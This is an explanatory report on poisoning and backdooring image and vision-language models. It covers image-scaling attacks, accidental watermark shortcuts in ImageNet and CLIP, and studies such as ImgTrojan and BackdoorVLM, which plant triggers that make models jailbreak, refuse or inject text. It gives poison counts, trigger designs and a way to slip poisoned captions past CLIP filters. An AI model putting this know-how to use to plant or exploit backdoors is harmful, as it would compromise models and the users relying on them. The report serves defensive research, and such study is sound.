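### How resizing can hide a picture

Even a careful reviewer may not see the same image the model gets, because people usually check images at full size and the model gets a smaller version. Shrinking an image can accidentally turn a small logo into a smudge. An attacker can also design an image to look different when it is shrunk, which security researchers call an image-scaling attack.

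The attack depends on how software shrinks an image. Some methods average all the pixels in an area, while faster ones use only a few of them and ignore the rest. Take a row of eight pixels with these brightness values:

200, 200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 200, 40

Suppose the software reduces the row to two pixels. If it averages each group of four, it gets 160 and 160, which is fairly light. If it keeps only the last pixel in each group, it gets 40 and 40, which is nearly black. In the second case, the model receives a dark area where a person looking at the full row sees a light one with a little dark speckling.

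The same effect in two dimensions can hide one picture inside another. Reducing an image from 512 by 512 pixels to 224 by 224 leaves about 19% as many pixels. If the resizing method keeps single pixels, the other 81% don't affect the result, even though they make up most of what a person sees. The full-size picture could therefore look like an ordinary photo to a reviewer while the small one contains an overlay. Quiring and Rieck applied this technique to training data in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020).

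To use this route, the attacker has to know the resizing method and the final size, since a picture hidden for one size generally won't appear at another. CommonPool images are shrunk twice, which makes the attack harder, although the settings are public. Developers can largely prevent the attack by using a resizing method that averages every pixel, and reviewers can check the resized image instead of the original. The attack is also harder against models that accept larger images, because resizing discards fewer pixels.

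An attacker who uses an ordinary-looking watermark has little need for any of this, because reviewers expect to see such marks on web images.

### Image poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners since each dataset's release and now returned different images. They found no attacks, and as of 2023 they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

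When the researchers compared how the pictures looked, only one domain in CC3M fitted the pattern. Its new owner was a speculator who had bought the name to resell it, and every image address on it returned an advertisement. A developer who downloaded the dataset would have received the same advertisement under a series of unrelated captions, even though this was not an attack. The researchers also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious.

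The search covered only two datasets and one type of attack, and it is now more than three years old. It also could not have caught anyone who published poisoned images on their own website before the curators collected them, because neither the site's owner nor the images would have changed.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online protest movement in August 2026 whose members hope to make AI models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Artists can also poison training data with Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago. It subtly changes a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong associations. Both are meant to make models worse in general or to discourage companies from using people's work without permission, not to plant a backdoor.

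## What models learn from watermarks when nobody is attacking

Even without an attacker, a model can learn to associate a watermark with an answer from ordinary web images. The best-studied example is ImageNet's "carton" class, where many training pictures of cardboard boxes have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. Researchers have since found such accidental associations in CLIP models and image generators.

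### The carton class and ImageNet-W

Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, classified 76% of the pictures in ImageNet's test set correctly but only 48% of the cartons, none of which has a watermark. It had learned to rely on the characters in watermarks to recognise cartons, so it did badly without them.

To measure this reliance, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W, a copy of the test set with a translucent watermark in the centre of every picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. They used two main measures:

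IN-W Gap = accuracy on ImageNet-W − accuracy on the original test set

Carton Gap = accuracy on the ImageNet-W cartons − accuracy on the original cartons

Adding a watermark to the test images lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, the largest drop in the study, but raised its accuracy on cartons from 48% to 88%. A model that ignored watermarks would show no change in either.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | IN-W Gap (points) | Carton Gap (points) | Change in average probability of "carton" (points) |
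|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| MAE, a much larger classifier | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B (ViT-H/14) | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |
| Average of all 19 models | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

The probabilities in the last column are averages over all the test pictures, only one in a thousand of which shows a carton. ResNet-50's average rose about a hundredfold, from 0.07% to 7.6%, but this accounts for only part of its 26.7-point drop in accuracy. The watermark must also have caused the model to give other wrong answers for many pictures, perhaps partly by covering the object.

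The evidence for CLIP is much weaker. The watermark helped CLIP models recognise real cartons but hardly ever made them mistake something else for one. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so a Carton Gap of 12 points is only six pictures. One result does suggest that the training data matters. On the carton pictures alone, the watermark raised the probability of "carton" by 12 to 14 points in the two CLIP models trained on LAION, where Li and colleagues had found watermarked cartons, but by less than two points in OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a different collection.

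### Other classes that respond to watermarks

Bykov and colleagues tested whether other classes respond to watermarks and whether the script matters. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made four marked copies of each, using random strings of seven Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. All the strings had the same font size, so they covered roughly similar areas. They ran the pictures through 20 ImageNet classifiers.

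A classifier gives every picture a score for each class. For each class, Bykov and colleagues calculated A, the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. If the mark makes no difference, A is 0.5. A mark can also lower a score, so they defined sensitivity as

d = max(A, 1 − A)

If marked pictures score higher for "broom" 90% of the time, A and d are both 0.9. If they score higher only 10% of the time, A is 0.1 but d is still 0.9.

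Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other three scripts. The classes most sensitive to the others, such as "web site" and "book jacket", normally involve writing. Brooms and aprons have no such connection to Chinese text, so the mark's effect can't come only from covering part of the picture. In GoogLeNet, an older classifier, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters.

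Bykov and colleagues also adapted one of these models, freezing a DenseNet-161 classifier and training a new final layer on Caltech-256, a different collection of object pictures. Some of the new classes were also sensitive to Chinese characters. Discarding the most sensitive 0.5% of the frozen model's features, about 11 of 2,208, greatly reduced this sensitivity, and discarding up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

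### Why CLIP learns to read

ImageNet classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, so a watermark helps only if it tends to occur with one of them. CLIP has to match each image to its own caption, and any word that appears in both makes this easier.

Suppose a batch contains two similar lighthouse photos, each with a different agency's mark, and their captions differ only in the agency's name. A model that can't read the marks has a 50% chance of choosing the right caption, for a penalty of −log 0.5, or 0.69. If reading the name raises the similarity to the right caption by 0.05, and the temperature τ is 0.1, the probability becomes

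p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05/0.1)) ≈ 0.62

The penalty falls to 0.47, although the model has learned nothing about lighthouses. Larger batches are more likely to contain such similar pairs, which increases the reward for reading the text in the image.

Web data offers many opportunities to do this. Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion LAION-2B images and compared the results with the captions. About a third of the images (664 million) contained at least one word from their captions. On average, 15% of the words in a caption appeared in the image, or 30% when counting near-matches to allow for misread letters.

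To find out how much this text affects CLIP scores, Lin and colleagues erased it and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they erased areas of the same image in the shape of another image's text.

| Images | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text | 0.336 |
| With text, after erasing other areas | 0.326 |
| With text, after erasing all the text | 0.297 |

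LAION's curators discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. Images with text averaged 0.056 above this cutoff, but only 0.017 above it once the text was removed. Many would probably have failed the filter without their text. The control had a much smaller effect, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture.

CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, was filtered with hand-written rules instead of CLIP scores. Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of its images, compared with 55% in LAION-2B, and only 6% of its caption words appeared in the image. This fits the idea that CLIP filtering favours images whose text repeats the caption, although the two collections differ in other ways.

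The filter doesn't favour every watermark. Some pairs scored higher after Lin and colleagues erased the text from the image. They cite a watermark unrelated to the picture as an example of distracting text. If the Northlight photo's caption were "Lighthouse at dusk", without the agency's name, the watermark might lower the pair's score.

Lin and colleagues then trained new CLIP models on different selections of three million LAION pairs. A model trained on a random selection classified 20.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy was almost the same, 19.3%, when every image contained text but none of it appeared in the caption. It fell to 1.2% when every word of the caption appeared in the image. Repeating the caption in the image therefore lowered accuracy far more than the presence of text did, though fully repeated captions are also shorter, which may explain some of the drop.

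Developers can't simply discard all images with text, because many users want models that can read things like receipts or road signs. Lin and colleagues also pretrained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures. Training only on images with text raised its accuracy on questions that require reading from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered it on ordinary visual questions from 71.1% to 68.9%. The ability to read printed words also lets a model recognise watermarks.

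### What later studies find

More recent studies look for associations that nobody suspected in advance. In *From What to How* (2025), Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues split CLIP's image vectors into thousands of components, most of them rarely active. Some components responded to recognisable things such as clip art. The researchers then measured how much each component contributed to a match between a picture and a class name.

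They flagged components that contributed far more than usual to a confident wrong match. If R is the contribution in a new picture, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for real examples of the class, the test is

z = (R − μ) / σ > 3

For example, if a component usually contributes 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a contribution of 0.04 gives z = 4 and would need inspection. The researchers then checked the flagged components by hand and found more than 220 failures. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane", and others from compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". The rest came from text in the picture or from misleading visual cues.

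Larger CLIP models did better but still made these mistakes. Describing the classes more fully also helped, especially when the pictures contained text. Even adding a phrase such as "an image of" before the class name made CLIP less likely to confuse a printed word with the object it names.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared matching images to class names with training a new classifier on CLIP's image vectors. The trained classifiers were less affected by text in images but relied more on misleading cues specific to their training data. One classifier, trained to detect melanoma, had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a skin lesion was not melanoma. When they added red to the test images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. Varying the redness during training cut the drop to about 5 points. A red tint is not an overlay, but a hospital's logo could mislead a classifier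 in the same way if it appeared mostly on healthy patients' scans.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for associations in image search. They rank a collection of pictures by how well a model thinks each one matches a query, then use another model to caption every picture. For each feature in the captions, they calculate

Δ = share of top-ranked pictures with the feature − share of all pictures with the feature

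When Apple's AIMv2 model ranked face photos for the query "person", pictures of Asian women were over-represented among the top results by 19 percentage points in one collection and 17 in another. Across all the models tested, 14 of 15 such associations went in the same direction in both collections, which suggests that they came from the models rather than from one unusual set of photos.

The study does not cover watermarks, and its method could easily miss them. Parent and colleagues prove that a captioner's mistakes shrink the measured difference to α − β times the true one, where α is how often the captioner mentions a feature that is present and β is how often it mentions one that isn't. If a captioner mentioned only 20% of watermarks and never invented one, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 2, below the study's usual 5-point minimum for reporting results.

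### Watermarks in generated images

Image generators can learn the connection in reverse and add watermarks to pictures they create from text. This became an issue in a lawsuit by Getty Images, a stock photo agency, against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Every picture on Getty's websites has a translucent grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, and a caption stored as alt text. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of these pictures to train its model.

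In November 2025, the High Court of Justice in England ruled in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that some generated watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks. According to the law firm Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the finding covered only specific examples of "iStock" and "Getty Images" watermarks from early versions of Stable Diffusion. The infringement fell under two rules of UK trade mark law, which cover identical marks and similar marks that are likely to confuse people.

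Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that Stability trained Stable Diffusion in the UK. The court rejected a further claim that the model was an illegal copy of Getty's pictures. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains that the model's weights do not store the original works. The model must therefore have learned the watermarks as patterns, much as it learned what a lighthouse looks like.

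Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the appeal as a copyright dispute, so it is unlikely to settle anything about watermarks.

### The birthday cakes in CC3M

The most detailed example of a natural backdoor involves whole pictures instead of watermarks. Huang and colleagues ranked the images in CC3M with their outlier detector and checked the most unusual ones by hand. They found 798 pictures of birthday cakes, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the data, roughly three times the share that can be enough to plant a deliberate backdoor in CLIP.

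To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make any picture match this caption. They used the usual formula for adding a trigger to an image, which combines a mask and a pattern. The search began with one of the cake pictures covering the whole image. Over 250 steps, it adjusted the mask and pattern to make the following total as small as possible:

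distance from the stamped image to the caption + α · size of mask + β · roughness of mask and pattern

The distance is between the two CLIP vectors. Penalising the mask's size keeps as much of the original picture uncovered as possible while still producing the match. The roughness penalty discourages scattered dots that happen to produce a match but don't resemble a real object.

The search recovered a recognisable birthday cake. When Huang and colleagues added it to ImageNet test pictures, their CC3M model matched 92.38% of them to the cake caption. They repeated the search on a model released by OpenCLIP and trained on CC12M, and the resulting pattern worked 98.92% of the time, so CC12M probably contains similar cake pictures.

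A search like this might find an effective pattern for any caption, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Huang and colleagues therefore tried it twice with "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. This supports their conclusion, but the shark searches started from random values, while the cake search started from a real cake. Even a model with no backdoor might match a picture to a cake caption if a cake covers much of the picture. Starting the control from a real shark photo would have been a fairer test.

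### Logos that attackers could reuse

An attacker may be able to exploit accidental associations without planting any training data. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak et al., 2024) collected about 87,000 logos from CC12M and tested which ones pushed a model towards a chosen answer by pasting each into the top-left corner of a set of test pictures and counting how often the model gave that answer. The study kept the 50 most effective logos for each answer, then removed any that showed the target itself, such as a logo with a traffic light in it.

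Adding the Adidas logo to a photo of a person could make a model label the person as greedy. Another organisation's logo made a model mistake a parking meter for a traffic light, probably because the logo was red, green and blue.

Qraitem and colleagues also looked for logos that three CLIP-based hateful-meme detectors associated with harmless content. As they pasted more of these logos into the corners of memes, the accuracy of two detectors fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing, and both missed almost all the hateful memes. An attacker would only need to submit images to a detector and see its answers. Finding the logos with a separate model and covering them restored more accuracy than averaging the detector's answers over several crops of the image, partly because cropping removed some of the memes' own text.

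A search through 87,000 logos will find some with unusually strong effects, so these results don't show that the training data paired Adidas with greed. The traffic light example probably depended on colour rather than captions. An attacker can use only the associations the search finds, and would still have to plant training examples to make a particular mark produce a particular answer.

The accidental cases make such an attack more plausible, because models learned these associations from data nobody designed to teach them. But the birthday cakes all looked similar and had identical captions, which made the association unusually easy to learn. Getty's watermark, by contrast, appears on hundreds of millions of different pictures with different captions.

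## What happens when a vision-language model is fine-tuned on poisoned images

Models learned the associations with birthday cakes and stock-photo marks described so far by accident. Researchers have also planted associations on purpose, and found that vision-language models can learn them from a small amount of fine-tuning data, although much depends on the trigger. About 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones can be enough when the trigger is a faint picture covering the whole image, but when it is a small patch, 200 mostly fail and 1,000 mostly succeed.

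### The earlier attack on CLIP

Many of these experiments build on the 2021 attack by Carlini and Terzis, who trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data. They put a checkerboard patch on ordinary images and replaced the captions with ones that mentioned a chosen object. The patch was 16 pixels wide and covered about 0.5% of a 224-pixel-wide image. Adding the patch to a new image made the model label the image as the chosen object about half the time.

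Attacks on ordinary classifiers usually need to poison 1% to 10% of the training data. Carlini and Terzis compare their result with earlier clean-label attacks that needed about 1%. Their own attack changed the captions, which gives an attacker more control, so the type of model may not explain the whole difference.

So few pairs are enough partly because the model sees them repeatedly. With batches of 1,024 pairs, one pass through CC3M takes about 2,930 batches, and a poisoned pair appears in roughly every tenth batch. Over the 30 passes in this experiment, the model trained on poisoned pairs about 9,000 times. Each time, the patch was an excellent clue to the caption because hardly any other image in the batch had one.

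Varied captions help the attack. Training can bring a poisoned image and its caption closer together by moving either vector, but the attack works only if the image's vector moves. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions that mentioned the target, because it is simpler to move all the images with a patch to one place than to move every caption separately.

As *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) explains, this changes how the model represents images, and not only where it draws the line between one answer and another. Carlini and Terzis measured the change by comparing the vectors of different images. Two ordinary images had an average similarity of about 0.1, whereas two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78. They expressed the gap as a score:

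z = (average similarity of patched images − average similarity of ordinary images) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary images. The gap of 0.68 was about five standard deviations, so σ must have been about 0.14. Measuring attack success directly had taken nearly 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, so Carlini and Terzis used this score for their other tests:

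- **Patch size.** A patch 2 pixels wide did not work, but one 4 pixels wide did. Making it wider than 16 pixels brought no clear benefit. The 11-pixel corner logo in the earlier example is within the range that worked, although a checkerboard has stronger contrast than most logos.
- **Position.** With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch that always appeared in the same corner gave a score of 2.5, while one in random positions had almost no effect. With more than 300 pairs, random positions worked far better.
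- **Dataset size.** The effect of 300 poisoned pairs was about the same in a dataset of 50,000 as in one of three million. The effect of 75 pairs weakened once the dataset reached two million.
- **Model size.** The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it worked consistently on one with 30 million.

The third result supports the idea that an attacker needs a certain number of examples, whatever share of the data they make up. It also suggests that this number rises somewhat for very large datasets, at least when the attacker has few examples.

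### One poisoned photo in a fine-tuning set

In *ImgTrojan*, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 9,198 images with detailed descriptions. They had replaced some of the descriptions with a jailbreak prompt, which is text that overrides a model's safety training. They tried two such prompts, one to make the model play an opposite version of itself and one to elicit a fictional character's hypothetical answer.

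| Poisoned images | Harmful answers, role-play prompt | Harmful answers, hypothetical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| 92 | 83.5% | 28.1% |

A single poisoned image raised the rate of harmful answers by the widely quoted 51.2 percentage points with the role-play prompt, but had no effect with the other prompt. The 51.2-point figure also slightly overstates the effect, because the baseline is a model fine-tuned on clean descriptions, which made it less likely to give harmful answers. Compared with the original LLaVA, which gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time, the increase is 38.4 points.

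In the attack, the user first asks the model to describe the poisoned photo, and the model responds with the jailbreak prompt. The user then makes a harmful request with that prompt already in the conversation. When Tao and colleagues skipped the first step, the success rate with 92 poisoned images fell from 83.5% to 20.3%.

A jailbreak prompt doesn't describe the photo it captions, so a filter that compares images with their captions might remove the pair. Tao and colleagues added the original description after the prompt and found that 78% of the poisoned pairs then passed a common CLIP filter. But the backdoor worked poorly in a model trained on these longer captions, which gave harmful answers only 17.1% of the time.

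### Small patches and faint pictures

An overlay has to work on pictures that the model has never seen, which is what *BackdoorVLM* tests. The benchmark uses LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters, and 20,000 clean examples of captions, questions and conversations. In the main experiments, the image encoder stays frozen while the projector and language model train. The benchmark covers five kinds of harm:

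- **Targeted refusal:** the model refuses to answer an ordinary question.
- **Malicious injection:** it answers normally, then adds a sentence chosen by the attacker.
- **Jailbreak:** it complies with a harmful request.
- **Concept substitution:** it calls one thing by another's name, in this case a car a banana.
- **Perceptual hijack:** it describes a different picture, in this case the Mona Lisa.

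The table gives attack success rates for two triggers: a 30-pixel-wide square of random noise in a random position, and the Hello Kitty picture laid faintly over the whole image.

| Harm | Patch, 1% poisoned (LLaVA) | Patch, 5% poisoned (LLaVA) | Faint picture, 1% poisoned (LLaVA) | Faint picture, 1% poisoned (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Malicious injection | 0.0% | 98.3% | 93.5% | 29.9% |
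| Jailbreak | 32.3% | 99.7% | 95.4% | 69.0% |
| Concept substitution | 17.1% | 71.7% | 70.2% | 36.3% |
| Perceptual hijack | 0.6% | 65.4% | 93.8% | 72.2% |

At 1% poisoning, the patch had little effect. Even for jailbreaks, the model complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present, compared with 26.1% when it was absent. The faint picture worked well on LLaVA but much less reliably on Qwen2.5-VL, the newer model.

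Researchers call the faint cartoon a blended trigger. Its similarity to a translucent watermark is an inference, not a finding of the benchmark. The cartoon fills the frame with large coloured shapes, whereas a stock agency's watermark has thin letters and leaves most of the photo untouched.

*BackdoorVLM* suggests that the faint picture works better because it changes so much of the image. Heatmaps of the encoder's attention fit this explanation. Attention was concentrated on one small spot with the patch but spread out with the faint picture, so the model may need to detect only part of the faint picture. If so, a watermark repeated across a photo should be easier to learn than a single logo in the corner.

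The frozen encoder in the main *BackdoorVLM* experiments may also be part of the reason, because it could not adapt to the poisoned images. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP's encoder on theirs, so it could learn to represent their patch strongly.

### Whether the number or the share matters

The patch needed 1,000 poisoned examples instead of 200, but this doesn't show whether the higher number or the higher share made the difference. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate the two. They poisoned as little as 0.2% of a fine-tuning set of 350,000 examples from several sources, including CC3M. Their triggers included a patch and a faint picture, and they report success rates of up to 97%.

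| Experiment | Examples with a patch | Share of the data | Did the patch work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorVLM*, lower rate | about 200 | about 1% | Mostly no |
| *BackdoorVLM*, higher rate | about 1,000 | about 5% | Mostly yes |
| Liang and colleagues, large dataset | about 700 | 0.2% | Yes |

The patch worked at the lowest poisoned share in the table and failed only with the fewest poisoned examples. This fits the results of Carlini and Terzis for CLIP and those of Souly and colleagues for text-only models. The evidence is still weak, since the two studies used different models, tasks and patches. But if the pattern holds, a developer can't rely on a large fine-tuning set to dilute the poison.

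### When the pictures change style

An attacker usually doesn't know what kind of pictures people will show the finished model. Liang and colleagues tested how much this matters by using an image generator to redraw the training images in an expressionist or a realist style. They added triggers to 5% of the redrawn images, fine-tuned the model OpenFlamingo on the set, and tested it on two collections of ordinary photos. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger made the model answer "banana".

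| Trigger | Success after expressionist training images | Success after realist training images |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 8–13% | 14–23% |
| Faint picture | 99% | 97–98% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51–59% | 1% or less |

The patch stopped working as a trigger when the image style changed, but the faint picture was hardly affected. Liang and colleagues think the model had not learned to separate the patch from the style of the images containing it. Their attention maps show that the model attended to the patch in the new photos but relied more on the rest of the scene.

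This test was extreme because every training image had been redrawn. When Liang and colleagues mixed in images in the original style, the patch kept a high success rate until redrawn images made up roughly 90% of the set. Most fine-tuning sets contain many ordinary photos, so a change of style might protect a real model much less than these figures suggest.

Liang and colleagues then designed a trigger to survive such changes, a yellow oval at 50% opacity placed over the parts of the image that mattered most to the model's answer. They scored each trigger by dividing its success rate on the new kind of image by its rate on the original kind, capped at 1. The oval averaged 0.68 across three models and both styles, compared with 0.32 for the patch and 0.99 for the faint picture.

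The oval's position is relevant to watermarks because stock agencies often put their names across the middle of a photo, where the main subject is. If covering the subject makes a model rely more on the trigger, a stock-photo mark could be easier to exploit than a corner logo, but nobody tested that in these experiments.

### Graffiti and translated questions

A patch of random noise would look strange in most photos, so some researchers have tried triggers that belong in the scene. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to add graffiti to walls and barriers in pictures from car cameras. They also translated the question about the picture from English into Chinese. They fine-tuned two small driving models with LoRA adapters and poisoned 2.5% to 10% of the examples.

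The combined trigger worked 87% of the time on the smaller model and 90% on the larger one, averaged over three poisoning rates. But most of the effect came from the translation. When Wang and colleagues trained separate models with only one half of the trigger, they got these averages:

| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and translation | 87% | 90% |
| Translation only | 85% | 95% |
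| Graffiti only | 30% | 12% |

At the highest poisoning rate, graffiti alone worked 65% of the time on the smaller model but only 20% on the larger one. One likely reason is that the graffiti varied in style and position between images, so the model had to learn to recognize graffiti in general instead of one fixed pattern. A stock agency's watermark varies much less. In the same study, a faint picture laid over the whole image worked 82% of the time on the smaller model and 65% on the larger.

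These figures are rough. Every individual success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests each test used only about 20 pictures with the trigger. The graffiti was also digital, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with paint on a real wall.

*BackdoorVLM* finds the same imbalance between words and images. In one test, it pairs the noise patch with an unusual word in the user's question. After fine-tuning on this pair, LLaVA refused 100% of the time when only the word was present and never when only the patch was.

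When an attack's trigger combines a word with an image patch, the word alone can sometimes set it off. Adding training examples that contain only half of the trigger, with normal answers, can make this less likely. For one attack on LLaVA, these examples cut the success rate of the word alone from 100% to 9%, while the word and patch together still worked 99% of the time. With a simpler pair of triggers, though, the word alone still worked 79% of the time.

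Typed words make better triggers than watermarks, so an attacker who can influence what users type has little need for one. Overlays are more useful to someone who can influence only the pictures, such as a seller uploading product photos to an online marketplace.

### Targets chosen after training

In most backdoor attacks, the attacker has to choose the output before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*. They pasted small pictures into the top-left corners of training images and replaced each caption with a description of the small picture. Because the small pictures were all different, the model couldn't memorise a single trigger and answer. It learned a general rule to describe the corner and ignore the rest of the image.

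When Lin and colleagues tested a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 with new photos and new corner pictures, the model described the corner picture 92% of the time. Two earlier attacks that tie triggers to fixed targets worked almost every time on combinations from the training data but never on new ones.

Even without poisoning, a model may mention a picture in the corner. A clean LLaVA-1.6 produced the target description 43% of the time, so poisoning added about 49 points to reach the 92% success rate. The corner picture was large for an overlay, at 64 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, or 8% of the area. With a 32-pixel picture, the success rate fell to 72%.

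Lin and colleagues also replaced the visible picture with a faint pattern in the same corner, computed so that a public image encoder would produce nearly the same vectors for both. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. It worked 86% of the time on the poisoned model and less than 2% of the time on a clean one. Results for Qwen3-VL were somewhat lower, at 80% for the visible picture and 78% for the faint pattern.

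This kind of backdoor would be more flexible than one tied to a single logo, because an attacker could choose the model's output after it was deployed and then make a matching overlay. Lin and colleagues used pictures, but a similar rule for printed text seems plausible, since many image encoders can recognize text.

### Text backdoors that work through images

A model can also respond to a malicious image when none of its training images were poisoned. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text alone, leaving the image encoders unchanged, to plant a backdoor triggered by a word or phrase in the user's question. They then looked for images that would trigger the same backdoor.

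This is possible because the language model receives one long sequence of vectors, some from the image and some from the question. Suppose the word "OpenAI" is the trigger, and the language model receives the vector t for it. Wang and colleagues look for a small change to the image, δ, that makes one of the image's vectors nearly the same as t:

h(x + δ) ≈ t

Here x is the original image and h is one of the vectors the projector outputs. If the match is close enough, the language model responds as if the user had typed the trigger, even though the question contains nothing unusual. The search needs only the encoder and projector, which are much smaller than the language model, so it takes relatively little compute.

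The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights and must already know the text trigger, which rules out most outsiders. The altered image also contains a computed pattern, not a watermark a person could recognise. The attack matters most to developers who download a checkpoint and assume that clean images will keep it safe.

### What the experimenters chose

All of these attacks target open models, mostly small ones. The driving models' language components have fewer than a billion parameters, and most of the other models have about seven billion. None of the experiments covers a leading commercial model, whose developers may use different training methods and filter their data more strictly. Larger models are not necessarily safer. Carlini and Terzis found that larger CLIP models were easier to backdoor, and the combined graffiti trigger worked slightly better on the larger driving model.

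The researchers also chose the poisoning rate. Rates of 5% or 10% are useful for comparing triggers, but they don't measure how often an attacker could get that many examples into a real dataset. In every image-poisoning experiment, the attacker chooses the text paired with the poisoned images. An attacker who buys an expired web domain can't do that, nor can one whose captions the developer replaces.

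Most of the triggers are nearly identical in training and testing, but a real watermark changes size when a website resizes the photo and may lose detail when the site compresses the file. Position seems to matter less, at least when it varies across the training images. Lin and colleagues found that moving their corner picture to random places lowered the success rate only from 92% to 90%.

The studies also define success differently. *BackdoorVLM* requires the exact refusal sentence, Tao and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge whether an answer was harmful, and Lin and colleagues counted any caption similar enough to the target. Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

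### Where the model stores the association

Developers could protect a model more easily if they knew which part learns the backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* investigates this by training different parts of LLaVA-1.5 on the same poisoned data while keeping the rest frozen. The trigger is the noise patch, and the poisoning rate is 5%.

| Parts trained | Targeted refusal | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
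|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 99.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three | 99.9% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| Language model and projector, with LoRA | 99.5% | 82.3% | 93.6% |

A fixed refusal is simple enough that either the encoder or the language model can learn it alone. The other two harms depend more on which part is trained. Training the encoder works better for making the model respond as if shown a different picture, while training the language model works better for swapping one word for another.

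Neither freezing the encoder nor using LoRA therefore gives much protection against a patch at this poisoning rate. The LoRA version was more vulnerable to perceptual hijacks than the version with full training of the same parts. The two training methods may need different settings, so this doesn't prove that LoRA itself increases the risk.

Tao and colleagues repeated the *ImgTrojan* attack with 92 poisoned images, training only one small part of the model at a time. With the role-play prompt, the success rate was 22% when they trained only the projector, 45% for the language model's first four layers, 65% for the middle four and 45% for the last four. They conclude that the association forms mainly in the language model, particularly in its middle and later layers.

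That conclusion may be specific to their attack, which required the model to learn a whole paragraph of text. This is hard to do by adjusting the projector alone. Both studies also show where a backdoor can form when the other parts of the model are frozen, but it may form elsewhere when all the parts train together. A developer who repaired only the middle layers could miss part of the backdoor.

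### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Many developers fine-tune a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned, so it matters whether more training on clean data removes a backdoor. Tao and colleagues tested this by training the model fine-tuned on 92 poisoned images on another 10,000 clean examples. They measured harmful answers with and without the first step, in which the user asks the model to describe the photo.

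| Prompt and method | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, with description first | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| Role-play, direct request | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Hypothetical, with description first | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Hypothetical, direct request | 0.4% | 28.4% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is hard to erase because three of the four rates stayed about the same or rose. But the rate for the strongest attack fell by three-quarters to 20.3%, slightly below the 21.6% of harmful answers that LLaVA gave before it was poisoned.

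The clean training itself may also explain some of the increases. The clean examples came from LLaVA's own instruction data, and Tao and colleagues suggest that they made the model more willing to answer requests in general, so some of the harmful answers after clean training may have nothing to do with the poisoned photos. A fairer test would give the same extra training to a model that had never been poisoned and compare the two. The 39.6% rate is well above the original model's, so some of the backdoor may have survived, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

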